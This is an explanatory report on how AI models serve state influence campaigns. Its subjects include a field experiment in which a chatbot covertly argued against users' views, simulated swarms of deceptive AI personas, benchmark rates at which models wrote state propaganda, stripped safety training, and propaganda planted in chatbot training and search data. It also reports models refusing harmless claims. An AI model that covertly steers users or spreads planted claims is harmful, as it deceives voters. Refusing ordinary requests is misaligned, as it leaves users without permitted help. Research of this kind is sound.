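The eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues tested whether a chatbot can persuade people who are using it for their own purposes. They built an assistant with the usual features, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against the person's view on universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

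Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the question had been a ballot proposal, the hidden persuasion would have changed about 1% of votes, which could be due to chance, while the open conversation would have changed 21%.

The first reason for the difference is that basic income rarely came up. The assistant mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks only a third of the group had encountered it, so the researchers added an economics news story and some suggested questions about economics to the home page. Even then, 40% of the group never saw it mentioned.

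The second reason is that the mentions were weak. A typical conversation contained 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open one, and people who received at least one such argument moved only about 0.07 standard deviations. Users were also slightly more likely to call the assistant biased and less willing to keep using it.

The researchers chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, so a chatbot would probably have even fewer chances to persuade people in real use. But they gave the chatbot only a restrained instruction. A company could train its model to be more persuasive, or a state could plant sources for the chatbot to cite.

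The experiment more closely resembles a company secretly steering its own chatbot than a state running personas, because a persona can argue openly and join forums where people already discuss politics. The open conversation is therefore a better guide to how persuasive a model might be as a persona, but the number of people who would talk to it needs a separate estimate.

### From one conversation to a population

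Suppose a state targets 10 million people. If 1% of them start a conversation with its chatbot or persona, half of those finish it, and 4% of those who finish change their position, the result is

10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.04 = 2,000 people, or 0.02% of the target.

The 4% matches the figure Rand gave for American participants, about one in 25 of whom reported a change in voting intention, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. In Canada and Poland it was about one in 10. The 21% from the basic income experiment is a generous upper figure, because people hold firmer views of candidates than of basic income. The table uses all three figures and varies the share of people who start.

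| Share who start | People who finish | Persuaded at 4% | Persuaded at 10% | Persuaded at 21% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 200 | 500 | 1,050 |
| 1% | 50,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,500 |
| 10% | 500,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 105,000 |

The result varies about fivefold between the least and most persuasive conversations, and 100-fold between the lowest and highest shares of people who start one. Only the bottom right-hand figure, just over 1% of the target, would decide an election as close as Wisconsin's in 2016. The effect also fades. If a third remained after a month, the original 2,000 would fall to about 670.

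If the operator pays people to talk to a chatbot, it is realistic to expect 1% of those who see the advert to start a conversation. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, 102 (1.2%) wrote to the chatbot and 73 (0.9%) wrote at least twice. A university placed the advert, and people might trust an unknown sponsor less.

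### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments with over 10,000 Americans to compare Claude models with videos of people and real campaign adverts. The chatbots were about as persuasive as the videos. In the first experiment, both raised support for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. The chatbots were told to listen and build rapport. The British experiments later found that such methods persuade people less than supplying facts, which may explain why the chatbots weren't more persuasive than the videos.

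The researchers estimated the cost per persuaded voter by dividing the cost of a conversation, or of showing an advert once, by its lasting effect. For the unpaid Meta advert, that is $3.68 ÷ 0.05, or about $74.

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Cost per persuaded voter | Likely scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advert, no payment | $3.68 | $74 | Not estimated |
| Meta advert offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 | 57,000 votes from 130 million adults |
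| Paid survey panel | $2.39 | $48 | 5,500 votes from 110,000 members |
| YouTube advert that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | $100 | 21,000 votes from 42 million viewers in a month |

Running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation. A free model would have cut the cost per persuaded voter on Meta from $74 to about $73, because nearly all the money was spent finding people willing to talk. A model twice as persuasive would halve that cost, but the same small share of people would respond.

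The comparison with adverts favours chatbots. Chen and colleagues assumed that adverts would have only 1% of their experimental effect in real life, the lowest of 12 experts' estimates, but they didn't reduce the chatbots' effect at all. With the experts' median estimate of 14%, a YouTube advert would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Applying the same 14% to the chatbot on Meta would raise its cost to over $500 per persuaded voter. These figures are too uncertain to show which method is cheaper.

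A covert operator could use personas instead of advertising, but would then have to build accounts that people reply to. The covert accounts that Two Six Technologies studied on X rarely got even a like, which takes far less effort than a nine-minute conversation.

Changing a dozen minds would be negligible in a national election but could matter inside a protest movement or a newsroom. If an agent wrote to 500 of an activist's contacts, half replied, half of those finished the conversation and 10% of those who finished changed their position, it would have persuaded about 12 people. The MEK-linked operators had that kind of access to contacts through the activist they impersonated.

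## Simulated campaigns and tests of model refusals

The persuasion experiments mostly tested one model talking to one person. A state could instead run hundreds of personas that seem to agree with one another, but nobody could ethically test that on a real country. Researchers have therefore simulated such campaigns, with AI agents playing both the operators and the audience on an artificial social network. The simulations show that agents can coordinate a campaign with little supervision, but they don't show that real people would believe it. Other researchers have tested whether models refuse to do this kind of work.

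### The argument about manufactured consensus

In a 2026 *Science* paper, Schroeder and colleagues define an AI swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adapt to people's reactions, need little supervision and work across platforms. They argue that a swarm could join communities that rarely talk to each other, promote the same view in each community's own style and like its own posts. Members would then see what looked like agreement between people who normally disagree. Since people often rely more on what their peers seem to think than on evidence, some would change their minds and repeat the view themselves.

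The argument depends on readers mistaking one source for many. If a hundred people reach the same conclusion separately, their mistakes tend to cancel out, so their agreement is good evidence. A hundred personas run by one operator are no better evidence than one person, but a reader who can't tell that they share an operator will be far too confident in the conclusion.

Schroeder and colleagues expect these harms mainly where platforms reward coordinated posting, and think people might respond by moving to smaller groups or relying more on established news outlets. They also recommend simulation, because defenders can't see how an adversary's swarm makes decisions.

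### Agents that coordinate with each other

In a typical simulation, each agent is a language model with a written profile and a record of its past actions. In every round, software shows each agent some posts, and the agent can post, reply, share or stay silent. The researchers know which accounts belong to the campaign and can rerun the simulation on the same network with one thing changed.

Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, built a network of 50 agents. They instructed ten of them, the operators, to promote a political candidate and a new hashtag. The other 40 were ordinary users modelled on real Twitter accounts from 2020, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. Nobody directed the operators during a run. The researchers compared three levels of team structure, with three runs of 50 rounds at each. At the first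 level, the operators knew only their goal. At the second, they also knew which accounts were their teammates. At the third, they also reviewed their results every five rounds and agreed on tactics.

| Measure | Shared goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' shares that went to each other's posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Overlap in what operators shared (0.11 for ordinary users) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
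| Shares by ordinary users, per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users, per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Original posts containing the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |

Knowing their teammates helped the operators coordinate almost as much as planning together did, and Orlando and colleagues conclude that coordination doesn't need central leadership. Their evidence is weaker than it looks. According to their appendix, the instructions naming the teammates also told the operators to coordinate, so they may have just done as they were told. The differences in hashtag use could also be due to chance, because results varied widely between the three runs in which the operators had only a shared goal.

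Team structure mostly made the operators support each other more. Ordinary users shared more of the operators' posts but didn't comment more, and the audience didn't become more varied. Spamouflage had a similar weakness, since its accounts mostly reacted to one another. This pattern also helps investigators link accounts.

### A simulated campaign with 1,000 operators

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a much larger campaign, with 10,000 ordinary users and 1,000 operators. Three of the researchers had also worked on the *Science* paper. A manager agent, which never posted, read progress reports and sent the operators private guidance. The researchers chose the aims and divided the campaign into ten phases, from studying the audience to evaluating the results, while the agents chose the individual actions. One campaign tried to raise both trust in Russia and support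 for eating insects, and another tried to lower trust in public institutions.

Every user had a score from 0 to 10 for each attitude. When a user encountered a post, a language model rated it, and the software changed the user's score by

change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × user's openness to change × repetition weight × topic's update rate × direction × rater's confidence.

The repetition weight falls each time a user sees the same post again. The researchers also ran each network without any operators, and calculated

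lift = change with the campaign − change without it.

Over 13 pairs of runs, the lift was 0.13 points for both trust in Russia and eating insects, or about 1% of the scale. Trust in public institutions fell by 0.34 points more than without the campaign, or about 3% of the scale. These shifts were too consistent to be due to chance. A run with 100,000 users tested only whether the system would work at that size.

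The consistency shows that the simulator is reliable, but not that real people would react the same way. The size of the shift depends on an update rate that the researchers chose, and doubling it would have made each post move opinions twice as far. The same model, Gemma 4 31B, wrote the posts, chose the users' actions and rated how persuasive the posts were. Olejnik and colleagues say their results don't estimate real-world persuasion.

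Olejnik makes the stronger claim in *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation* that AI systems can now operate a whole campaign. That is a fair description of the simulation, where nobody approved individual actions. But the simulated platform had no moderators removing accounts, and the manager's reports showed how far users' attitudes had moved. The sponsors in the leaked contractor files didn't have this information, and an agent on a real platform would mostly see likes and views.

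### How closely simulations match real networks

Operators made up one in five accounts in the 2025 study and one in 11 in IO Factory. To match IO Factory's ratio on a platform with 10 million ordinary users, a state would need a million working accounts. About half the users in IO Factory interacted with an operator, whereas the median American in the study of Russian Twitter posts received none of those posts in the last month of the 2016 campaign.

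For *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels covering the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran. They had a language model imitate 100 of these channels, using their posts from March to May 2025. They then compared its output with what the channels actually posted from June to August, a period that included the war between Israel and Iran.

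The simulation followed the daily rise and fall in messages about the conflict fairly well, with a correlation of 0.86, against 0.64 for a simple statistical model. But on the first day of the war, the real channels posted 10.6 times as many messages about the conflict as on a typical day the week before, while the simulated channels posted only 2.2 times as many, or 3.0 times after the researchers adjusted the model. The simulated channels also forwarded the same posts too often. Of the posts that any of them forwarded, 3.2% reached four or more channels, compared with 1.1% in reality. If simulated users in other studies also forward the same posts too often, those studies will exaggerate how far a campaign's posts spread.

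Antonakaki and Ioannidis also planted invented campaigns in the real messages and in the simulation, then tested five ways to detect them. In the real messages, a method that compares the meaning of posts found the busy campaigns, even across languages, but missed the quiet ones. In the simulation every method failed, because the simulated channels were about 40 times more alike than real ones, so the campaigns didn't stand out. Schroeder and colleagues want to use simulated swarms to improve detection, but the simulations would first have to become much more varied.

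### Which steps have experimental support

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, tested whether groups of real people and AI agents adopt the agents' conventions. People and agents described the same abstract shape to random partners for 40 rounds. When agents made up an eighth of the group, the group settled on the people's descriptions. At a third or a half, the group agreed less. At three quarters, it agreed strongly again, but on the agents' descriptions. People at first resisted wording they thought came from an AI, but adopted it as it became common.

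This supports the idea that people follow an apparent majority. But the agents took over only when they were a large majority, and people have much less reason to defend their description of a shape than their politics. Fewer agents may be needed if they are stubborn. When the researchers told agents making up a third of the group to stick to their own wording, they had more influence on the ideas in the final descriptions, though the group agreed less.

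| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Agents coordinate with little supervision | Supported, but only in simulations |
| Personas escape detection | Partly supported: quiet campaigns escaped methods that use public posts, but platforms also have private data such as login records |
| Personas win the trust of real communities | Untested at scale; most exposed campaigns failed at this |
| People move towards what a group seems to think | Partly supported, in a game about shapes |
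| Enough people move to change a country's politics | No experimental evidence |

The third step is the most important gap, because the simulations give operators an audience from the start. Effective operations still depend on local networks, according to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, so mixed teams of people and AI are more likely than fully autonomous campaigns.

### Which models refuse to spread state propaganda

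*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models from eight developers would promote claims from real state-backed sources. Each week, its software collects about a million articles and posts from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. The software selects claims that could do serious harm if many people believed them, and excludes from the scores any that an automated fact-check finds true. The researchers then ask each model to write social media content supporting a sample of 50 claims, wording each request in four ways without mentioning propaganda or the claim's origin.

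Another language model judges whether each reply made the claim more harmful (for example, by adding invented details), repeated it as given, or removed most of the harm. A tested model's compliance rate is the share of its replies that repeated the claim or made it more harmful. The judge's verdicts matched those of human raters 92% of the time.

| Developer and models | Compliance with state-media claims | Compliance with harmless claims |
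|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three Claude models | 9.0–13.2% | 70–72% |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | 25.3% | 88% |
| OpenAI, three GPT-5.6 models | 44.5–53.6% | 95–97% |
| DeepSeek, two V4 models | 61.7–66.6% | 96% |
| Google, two Gemini models | 63.8–65.7% | 98–100% |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | 66.5% | 91% |
| Z.ai, GLM 5.2 | 75.6% | 99% |
| Google, Gemma 4 31B | 78.3% | 97% |
| Mistral, three Ministral models | 87.9–90.7% | 95–97% |

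At least six of the 17 models are open-weight: Llama 4 Maverick, GLM 5.2, Gemma 4 31B and the three Ministral models. They were among the most compliant, at 66.5% to 90.7%. The Ministral models also made the claims more harmful in over 60% of their replies. But Google's Gemini models, whose weights are not public, were only slightly less compliant than Llama, so a developer's safety choices seem to matter as much as whether it releases the weights.

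A model can score low for reasons other than recognising propaganda. The Claude models failed to promote nearly a third of the 50 harmless claims in the table, which were uncontroversial facts such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics. Kimi K3 complied with 88% of the harmless claims but only 24% of well-documented claims critical of China, so part of its caution is probably political censorship. Newer models aren't always more cautious. Claude Opus 5 complied 13.2% of the time, compared with about 3% for its predecessor.

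The test was in English only, and Quelle and colleagues think it probably understates compliance in other languages. The test also shows how hard it is to refuse the right requests, because an ordinary person who believes a claim might ask for the same post that a state operator would, and the model has only the request to judge by.

### When another model will do the work

An operator needs only one willing model. The most compliant model in the test complied with 90.7% of the requests, so an operator who could choose among all 17 would get at least that share fulfilled. In practice, after ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the operators went ahead with other tools.

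Anyone who runs an open-weight model privately can also remove its safety training. *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026), a study by a NATO-affiliated centre with contributions from an AI security company, found that attempts to get misinformation from eight models succeeded between 5.75% and 80% of the time. The rate was highest for an open model whose safety training had been removed. IO Factory ran on an unaltered open-weight model, on hardware the researchers chose, so a state could run something similar without an AI company's permission.

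Refusals matter more when an operator wants a model to run the whole campaign. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test of whether models could plan and carry out an influence operation without human prompting. Anthropic's latest models refused nearly every task when safeguards were on. Without safeguards, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks, and Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. In an updated test, Anthropic found that a version of Opus 5 trained only to be helpful was still well below the level needed to run an operation by itself.

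This seems to conflict with IO Factory, where a much smaller model ran a campaign from start to finish. IO Factory's software probably did much of the difficult work by setting the order of the phases, giving agents a list of permitted actions, checking each action and measuring the results. A state that built similar software for real platforms could get more out of a modest open-weight model than Anthropic's results suggest, but it would still have to keep its accounts running and find out what its audience believed.

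## Tests of whether chatbots repeat planted propaganda

An operator who uses a model to write propaganda still has to find readers, whereas chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini already have users. If a state's claims get into a chatbot's answers, they can reach those users without the state needing accounts with followers. Researchers have tested whether this happens by asking chatbots about false claims that states have spread. Most of the widely used Western chatbots reject most of the claims, and they fail most often on subjects that reliable publications have barely covered.

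### Two ways into an answer

Planted text can reach a chatbot's answers through its training data or through web pages it fetches when someone asks a question.

Developers train models on huge collections of text, much of it scraped from public websites. If a phrase or opinion appears often enough in that text, the model learns to reproduce it, and its answers give no sign of where it came from. This route is slow, because a claim published today can only affect models trained later.

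A chatbot with live search queries a search engine, reads some of the results and summarises them, usually with links. A false story can reach its answers within hours and drop out again once better pages appear. NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, reported in *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, which NewsGuard links to live search. The share they answered without repeating the false claim rose from 51% to 65%, so live search seems to have produced more good answers as well as more bad ones.

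An invented report is a simple example of a data void. Decode39 describes a Russian influence operation that falsely claimed Human Rights Watch had found 450 Ukrainians dying each month while trying to cross the River Tisza to avoid the draft. Reliable outlets seldom write about reports that don't exist, so someone who searches for this one is likely to find mainly the sites spreading the claim.

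The best-known suspected case of LLM grooming is the Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of websites that pose as news outlets. Quelle and colleagues put it at about 150 domains and over 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites write nothing original and republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Few people read them, and one site gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people. The sites may also reach training data through Wikipedia, which developers commonly use to train models. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found Wikipedia articles that cited them.

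### The fake video about James Talarico

In October 2026 two videos on X showed a man who claimed to be a former student of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, and falsely accused Talarico of sexually assaulting him in 2012. The real former student said in Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) that he was not the man in the videos and that Talarico had never abused him. According to YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026), Graphika attributed the videos to Storm-1516 with high confidence and judged them very likely deepfakes. Clemson University and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, also attributed them to Storm-1516.

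Most of the sequence can be dated closely, because X's post numbers encode the time of posting and Lead Stories linked to time-stamped copies of the pages it checked.

| Time in Texas | Event |
|---|---|
| September | Someone opens an X account in the former student's name |
| 19 October | Early voting begins |
| 20 October, 10:10 | The account posts the videos |
| After the post | About 15 marketing bots share it, then larger political accounts, one with over 185,000 followers |
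| Within 24 hours | The videos pass 850,000 views |
| 21 October, morning | Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overview (the summary above its search results) repeat the claim |
| 21 October, 13:01 | Lead Stories searches Google News and finds no report of the claim by an established outlet |
| 21 October, by 13:46 | NewsGuard has published a rebuttal |

The details of the account and the bots come from *Russian Propaganda Operation Hits Talarico with Fake Sex Abuse Video* (Sellers, 2026), a commentator's summary of other people's research. The view count is from the threat intelligence company Alethea.

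*AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations by Jessica Brandt, who used to run the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, describes a NewsGuard test that asked chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. The only accuser was invented, so a bare "yes" would have been literally true but badly misleading. A good answer would have said that the claim came from an unverified video on a new account. Google's AI Overview also cited pages that didn't mention the accusation, which made its answer look sourced when it wasn't.

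The videos were only a day old, so the claim can't have come from training data, and the chatbots must have picked it up through live search or some other feed of recent posts. For more than a day, the planted posts had almost no competition from reliable reporting.

Brandt says it isn't clear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots or benefited by accident. An accident seems more likely. The group had made almost the same accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, in October 2024, and the bots and political accounts gave it a way to reach people on X. It would have had reason to post the videos even if no chatbot repeated the story.

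Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many people asked chatbots about Talarico that morning. If one view in a hundred led to a question, there would have been 8,500 questions. Many would have come from people careful enough to check the claim, and a wrong answer would have misled them.

### Why audits of the Pravda network disagree

NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (March 2025) concluded that the Pravda network was deliberately targeting chatbots. NewsGuard tested ten of them, including ChatGPT-4o, Claude and Grok, on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.5% of responses, debunked it in 48.2% and gave no clear answer in 18.2%.

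Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a far lower rate. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used the link to support the claim. Most of the others debunked the claim or warned that it was unverified, but about a third presented the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports".

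The choice of questions explains much of the gap. NewsGuard usually asks about each claim in three ways, which it describes in its test of voice assistants. An innocent prompt asks whether the claim is true, a leading prompt assumes that it is, and a malign prompt tells the model to write a script presenting it as fact. A chatbot that repeated claims only in response to malign prompts, and did so every time, would still score 33%. That score would show that propagandists can use the chatbot to write for them, which is what Quelle and colleagues tested, but not that planted text had influenced its answers.

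Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, and for counting some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation as if they had repeated it. Five of their own 13 questions came from NewsGuard's report and were plainly worded, such as "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?". These five produced 160 of the 416 answers. Even if all 21 failures had come from them, their failure rate would have been 13%, well below NewsGuard's 33.5%, so the choice of claims can't fully explain the gap between the two audits. The rest of the gap probably comes from the wording, the scoring and the six chatbots that only NewsGuard tested, though companies may also have made corrections in the weeks between the audits.

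### Grooming or data voids

Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that Pravda links would turn up in answers to all kinds of questions if grooming had worked, but only where better sources were missing if data voids were responsible. Three of their questions concerned broad claims that major outlets had already debunked, and none of the 96 answers to these linked to Pravda. Of the 34 links they found, 20 came from five questions that closely matched obscure Pravda stories, such as one about biological laboratories in Armenia, and 14 came from NewsGuard's questions. *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, an appendix to the study, shows that some of NewsGuard's questions, including the one about Truth Social, produced no links. Nearly all the links came from Copilot, so the search system behind a chatbot may matter more than the model.

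This is good evidence that Pravda sites don't displace reliable sources on well-covered subjects. It is weaker evidence about intent, because an operator who understood data voids would deliberately publish on obscure subjects and produce the same pattern. Maristany de las Casas (2025) notes in *Talking points* that hostile states may be doing this. The number of articles doesn't establish intent either, because an operator trying to influence chatbots and a contractor paid by the article would both publish thousands that nobody reads. The evidence of intent is firmer for the Social Design Agency, whose leaked plans set a target for AI "training".

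The study was also small and in English only, and we can learn little about other questions from 13 questions asked 32 times each. The study concludes that people are unlikely to come across such answers in ordinary use, because they would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards would have to fail. The Talarico case is an exception, because when a false story spreads on social media before journalists have checked it, many people ask the same specific question when reliable sources are scarcest.

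### State media and the language of the question

A government can also influence chatbots' answers openly. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six studies, five of them on China, that trace how state-controlled media affects models through their training data.

Researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, for wording from two collections of text that the Chinese state had written or selected. One held 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts, and the other held 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. Long matching passages appeared in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged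 from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the text had spread through copying.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive state phrases and asked for the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data.

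To test cause and effect, the researchers took Llama 2 13b, an open-weight model originally trained on little Chinese, and trained it further on Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Ordinary Chinese web pages and state-controlled news that the government had not scripted had a weaker effect. Asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

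The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared the answers, translated into one language, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose it about half the time, as they would by chance. The 75.3% measures how often the answers differed in that direction, not how large the difference was or whether either answer was false. Newer models gave similar results on real users' questions that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party.

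The sixth study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language. Where the press was less free, models were more likely to describe the government favourably in the local language than in English. This correlation may arise because people who write in a country's language like its government more. The extra training on Llama is the best evidence against this explanation, but nobody has trained a commercial model with and without state media.

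State media can shape chatbots' answers without a covert operation. State outlets publish in bulk, repeat the same phrases and often don't charge readers, censors remove competing views, and AI companies collect what is left. Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been unintentional. It still works like information laundering, because readers get the government's wording without being told where it came from. The effect is strongest for people who ask in Chinese, though the further training of Llama also changed its answers in English. This limits its use for swaying foreigners, but a well-funded state could publish more in other languages, and now has a reason to try.

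The effect persists in more capable models. In a larger comparison, a model judged answers to questions about China and found the Chinese version more favourable 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. Solomon Messing, a co-author, later reran the main studies on current models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. The newer models also completed far more of the memorised phrases.

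### Audits from 2026

The broadest recent comparison is *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which the American broadcaster NPR carried out with NewsGuard in mid-July. The testers took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and asked six chatbots one neutral and one leading question about each. An answer counted as a debunking only if it corrected the claim at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. About three-quarters of the answers did so. All six chatbots rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

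NPR also found that chatbots were less likely than a page of ordinary search results to leave a false story entirely unchallenged, although both cited state-linked sites at similar rates. So chatbots often identify propaganda in the pages they retrieve. AI summaries above search results did worse than the results themselves, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the claims most of the time. Google objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use. That is a good reason not to treat the failure rates as a measure of what most people see, but questions about a false story are usually rare until it spreads.

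Answers about a petition to impeach Taiwan's president varied greatly with the chatbot and its sources. In NPR's test, ChatGPT noted that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. In an audit, NewsGuard asked in Mandarin how many people had signed. DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the false claim that over a third of Taiwan's population had signed. Copilot cited an English-language site from a network of 13 fake news sites that French government investigators had found.

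Mediaweek's *Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users* (2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time. Planted pages are only one possible cause, since developers in China must also follow government rules on what their models may write.

| Date | Tester | Systems | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | NewsGuard | Ten chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o | 15 Pravda stories | Repeated the claim in 33.5% of answers |
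| April 2025 | Alyukov and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2 | 13 questions, asked 32 times each | Supported the claim in 5% |
| August 2025 | NewsGuard | Ten leading chatbots | False claims in the news | Repeated the claim in 35% |
| July 2026 | NPR | ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok, Claude | 15 state-backed stories, two questions each | Fell short of a clear debunking in about 25% |
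| August 2026 | NewsGuard, in Mediaweek | Seven Chinese chatbots | Ten pro-China claims | Failed to debunk in 53% |

These figures don't form a trend. NPR used no malign prompts, which would lower its failure rate, but counted muddled answers as failures, which would raise it. It also named products rather than model versions, and companies change the model behind a product without notice. To find out whether chatbots are improving, testers would have to ask the same kinds of question about fresh claims every few months, record the model versions, and report results for honest questions separately from those for requests to write propaganda.

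## Forecast of what more capable models would change for state campaigns

People have predicted since 2019 that language models would transform covert propaganda. They have mostly been right about how operators would use the models but wrong when they predicted sudden effects on elections. Some of the correct predictions came true years later than expected.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. It initially released only the smallest of four versions and held back the full model for nine months, partly because it feared that people would use the larger versions to generate fake news. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation and found people discussing misuse,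 but none who seemed able to carry it out. Solaiman and colleagues concede that governments are harder to monitor, and that several had experimented with such models.

The fear was years too early, since DC Weekly, the fake American news site, began using GPT-3 only in September 2023, four and a half years after the GPT-2 announcement. Another prediction in the 2019 paper holds up better. Because it was hard to get convincing text without close supervision, Solaiman and colleagues expected someone to build a public service for producing it in bulk, which unskilled people could then misuse. OpenAI itself launched a public service, ChatGPT, in November 2022.

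*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) draws on a workshop of 30 experts and lists seven ways models might change influence operations.

| Prediction in January 2023 | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| More propagandists, of more kinds | Partly true: one person in rural Bangladesh ran a whole content pipeline, but nobody has counted operators before and after |
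| Hired firms become more important | Probably true: French, Turkish and Russian firms sold campaigns that used AI, though the trade was already growing |
| Campaigns grow in scale | True from 2023: DC Weekly's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level |
| Existing methods become cheaper, such as testing messages on several platforms | True for drafting and translation, with little evidence on testing |
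| New tactics emerge, such as one-to-one chatbots | Barely begun: an agent posed as a real Iranian activist in live conversations, but few similar cases are public |
| Messages become more credible and persuasive | True in experiments, but the EEAS judged much of the AI material it found in real campaigns poor |
| Campaigns become harder to discover | Mixed: operators copy less text, but chat records and leftover instructions exposed several campaigns |

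The seven predictions leave out office work such as writing reports. In October 2026 OpenAI exposed a Russian operation it called "Dark Clark", whose operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Those reports gave investigators much of their evidence. Goldstein and colleagues also called the arrival of easy public tools a critical unknown, although ChatGPT had launched a few weeks before their 2023 paper came out. But they did suggest that propagandists might manipulate other people's chatbots, which propagandists now sometimes do by planting web pages.

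The warnings before the 2024 elections were about AI's effect on votes. *The AI Election Panic*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes (fake recordings or images made with AI) of politicians to "an atomic bomb". It also reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no significant evidence that AI had altered results. Matishak adds that American intelligence found no successful foreign interference in 2024, which was consistent with the assessments of the 2020 and 2022 elections.

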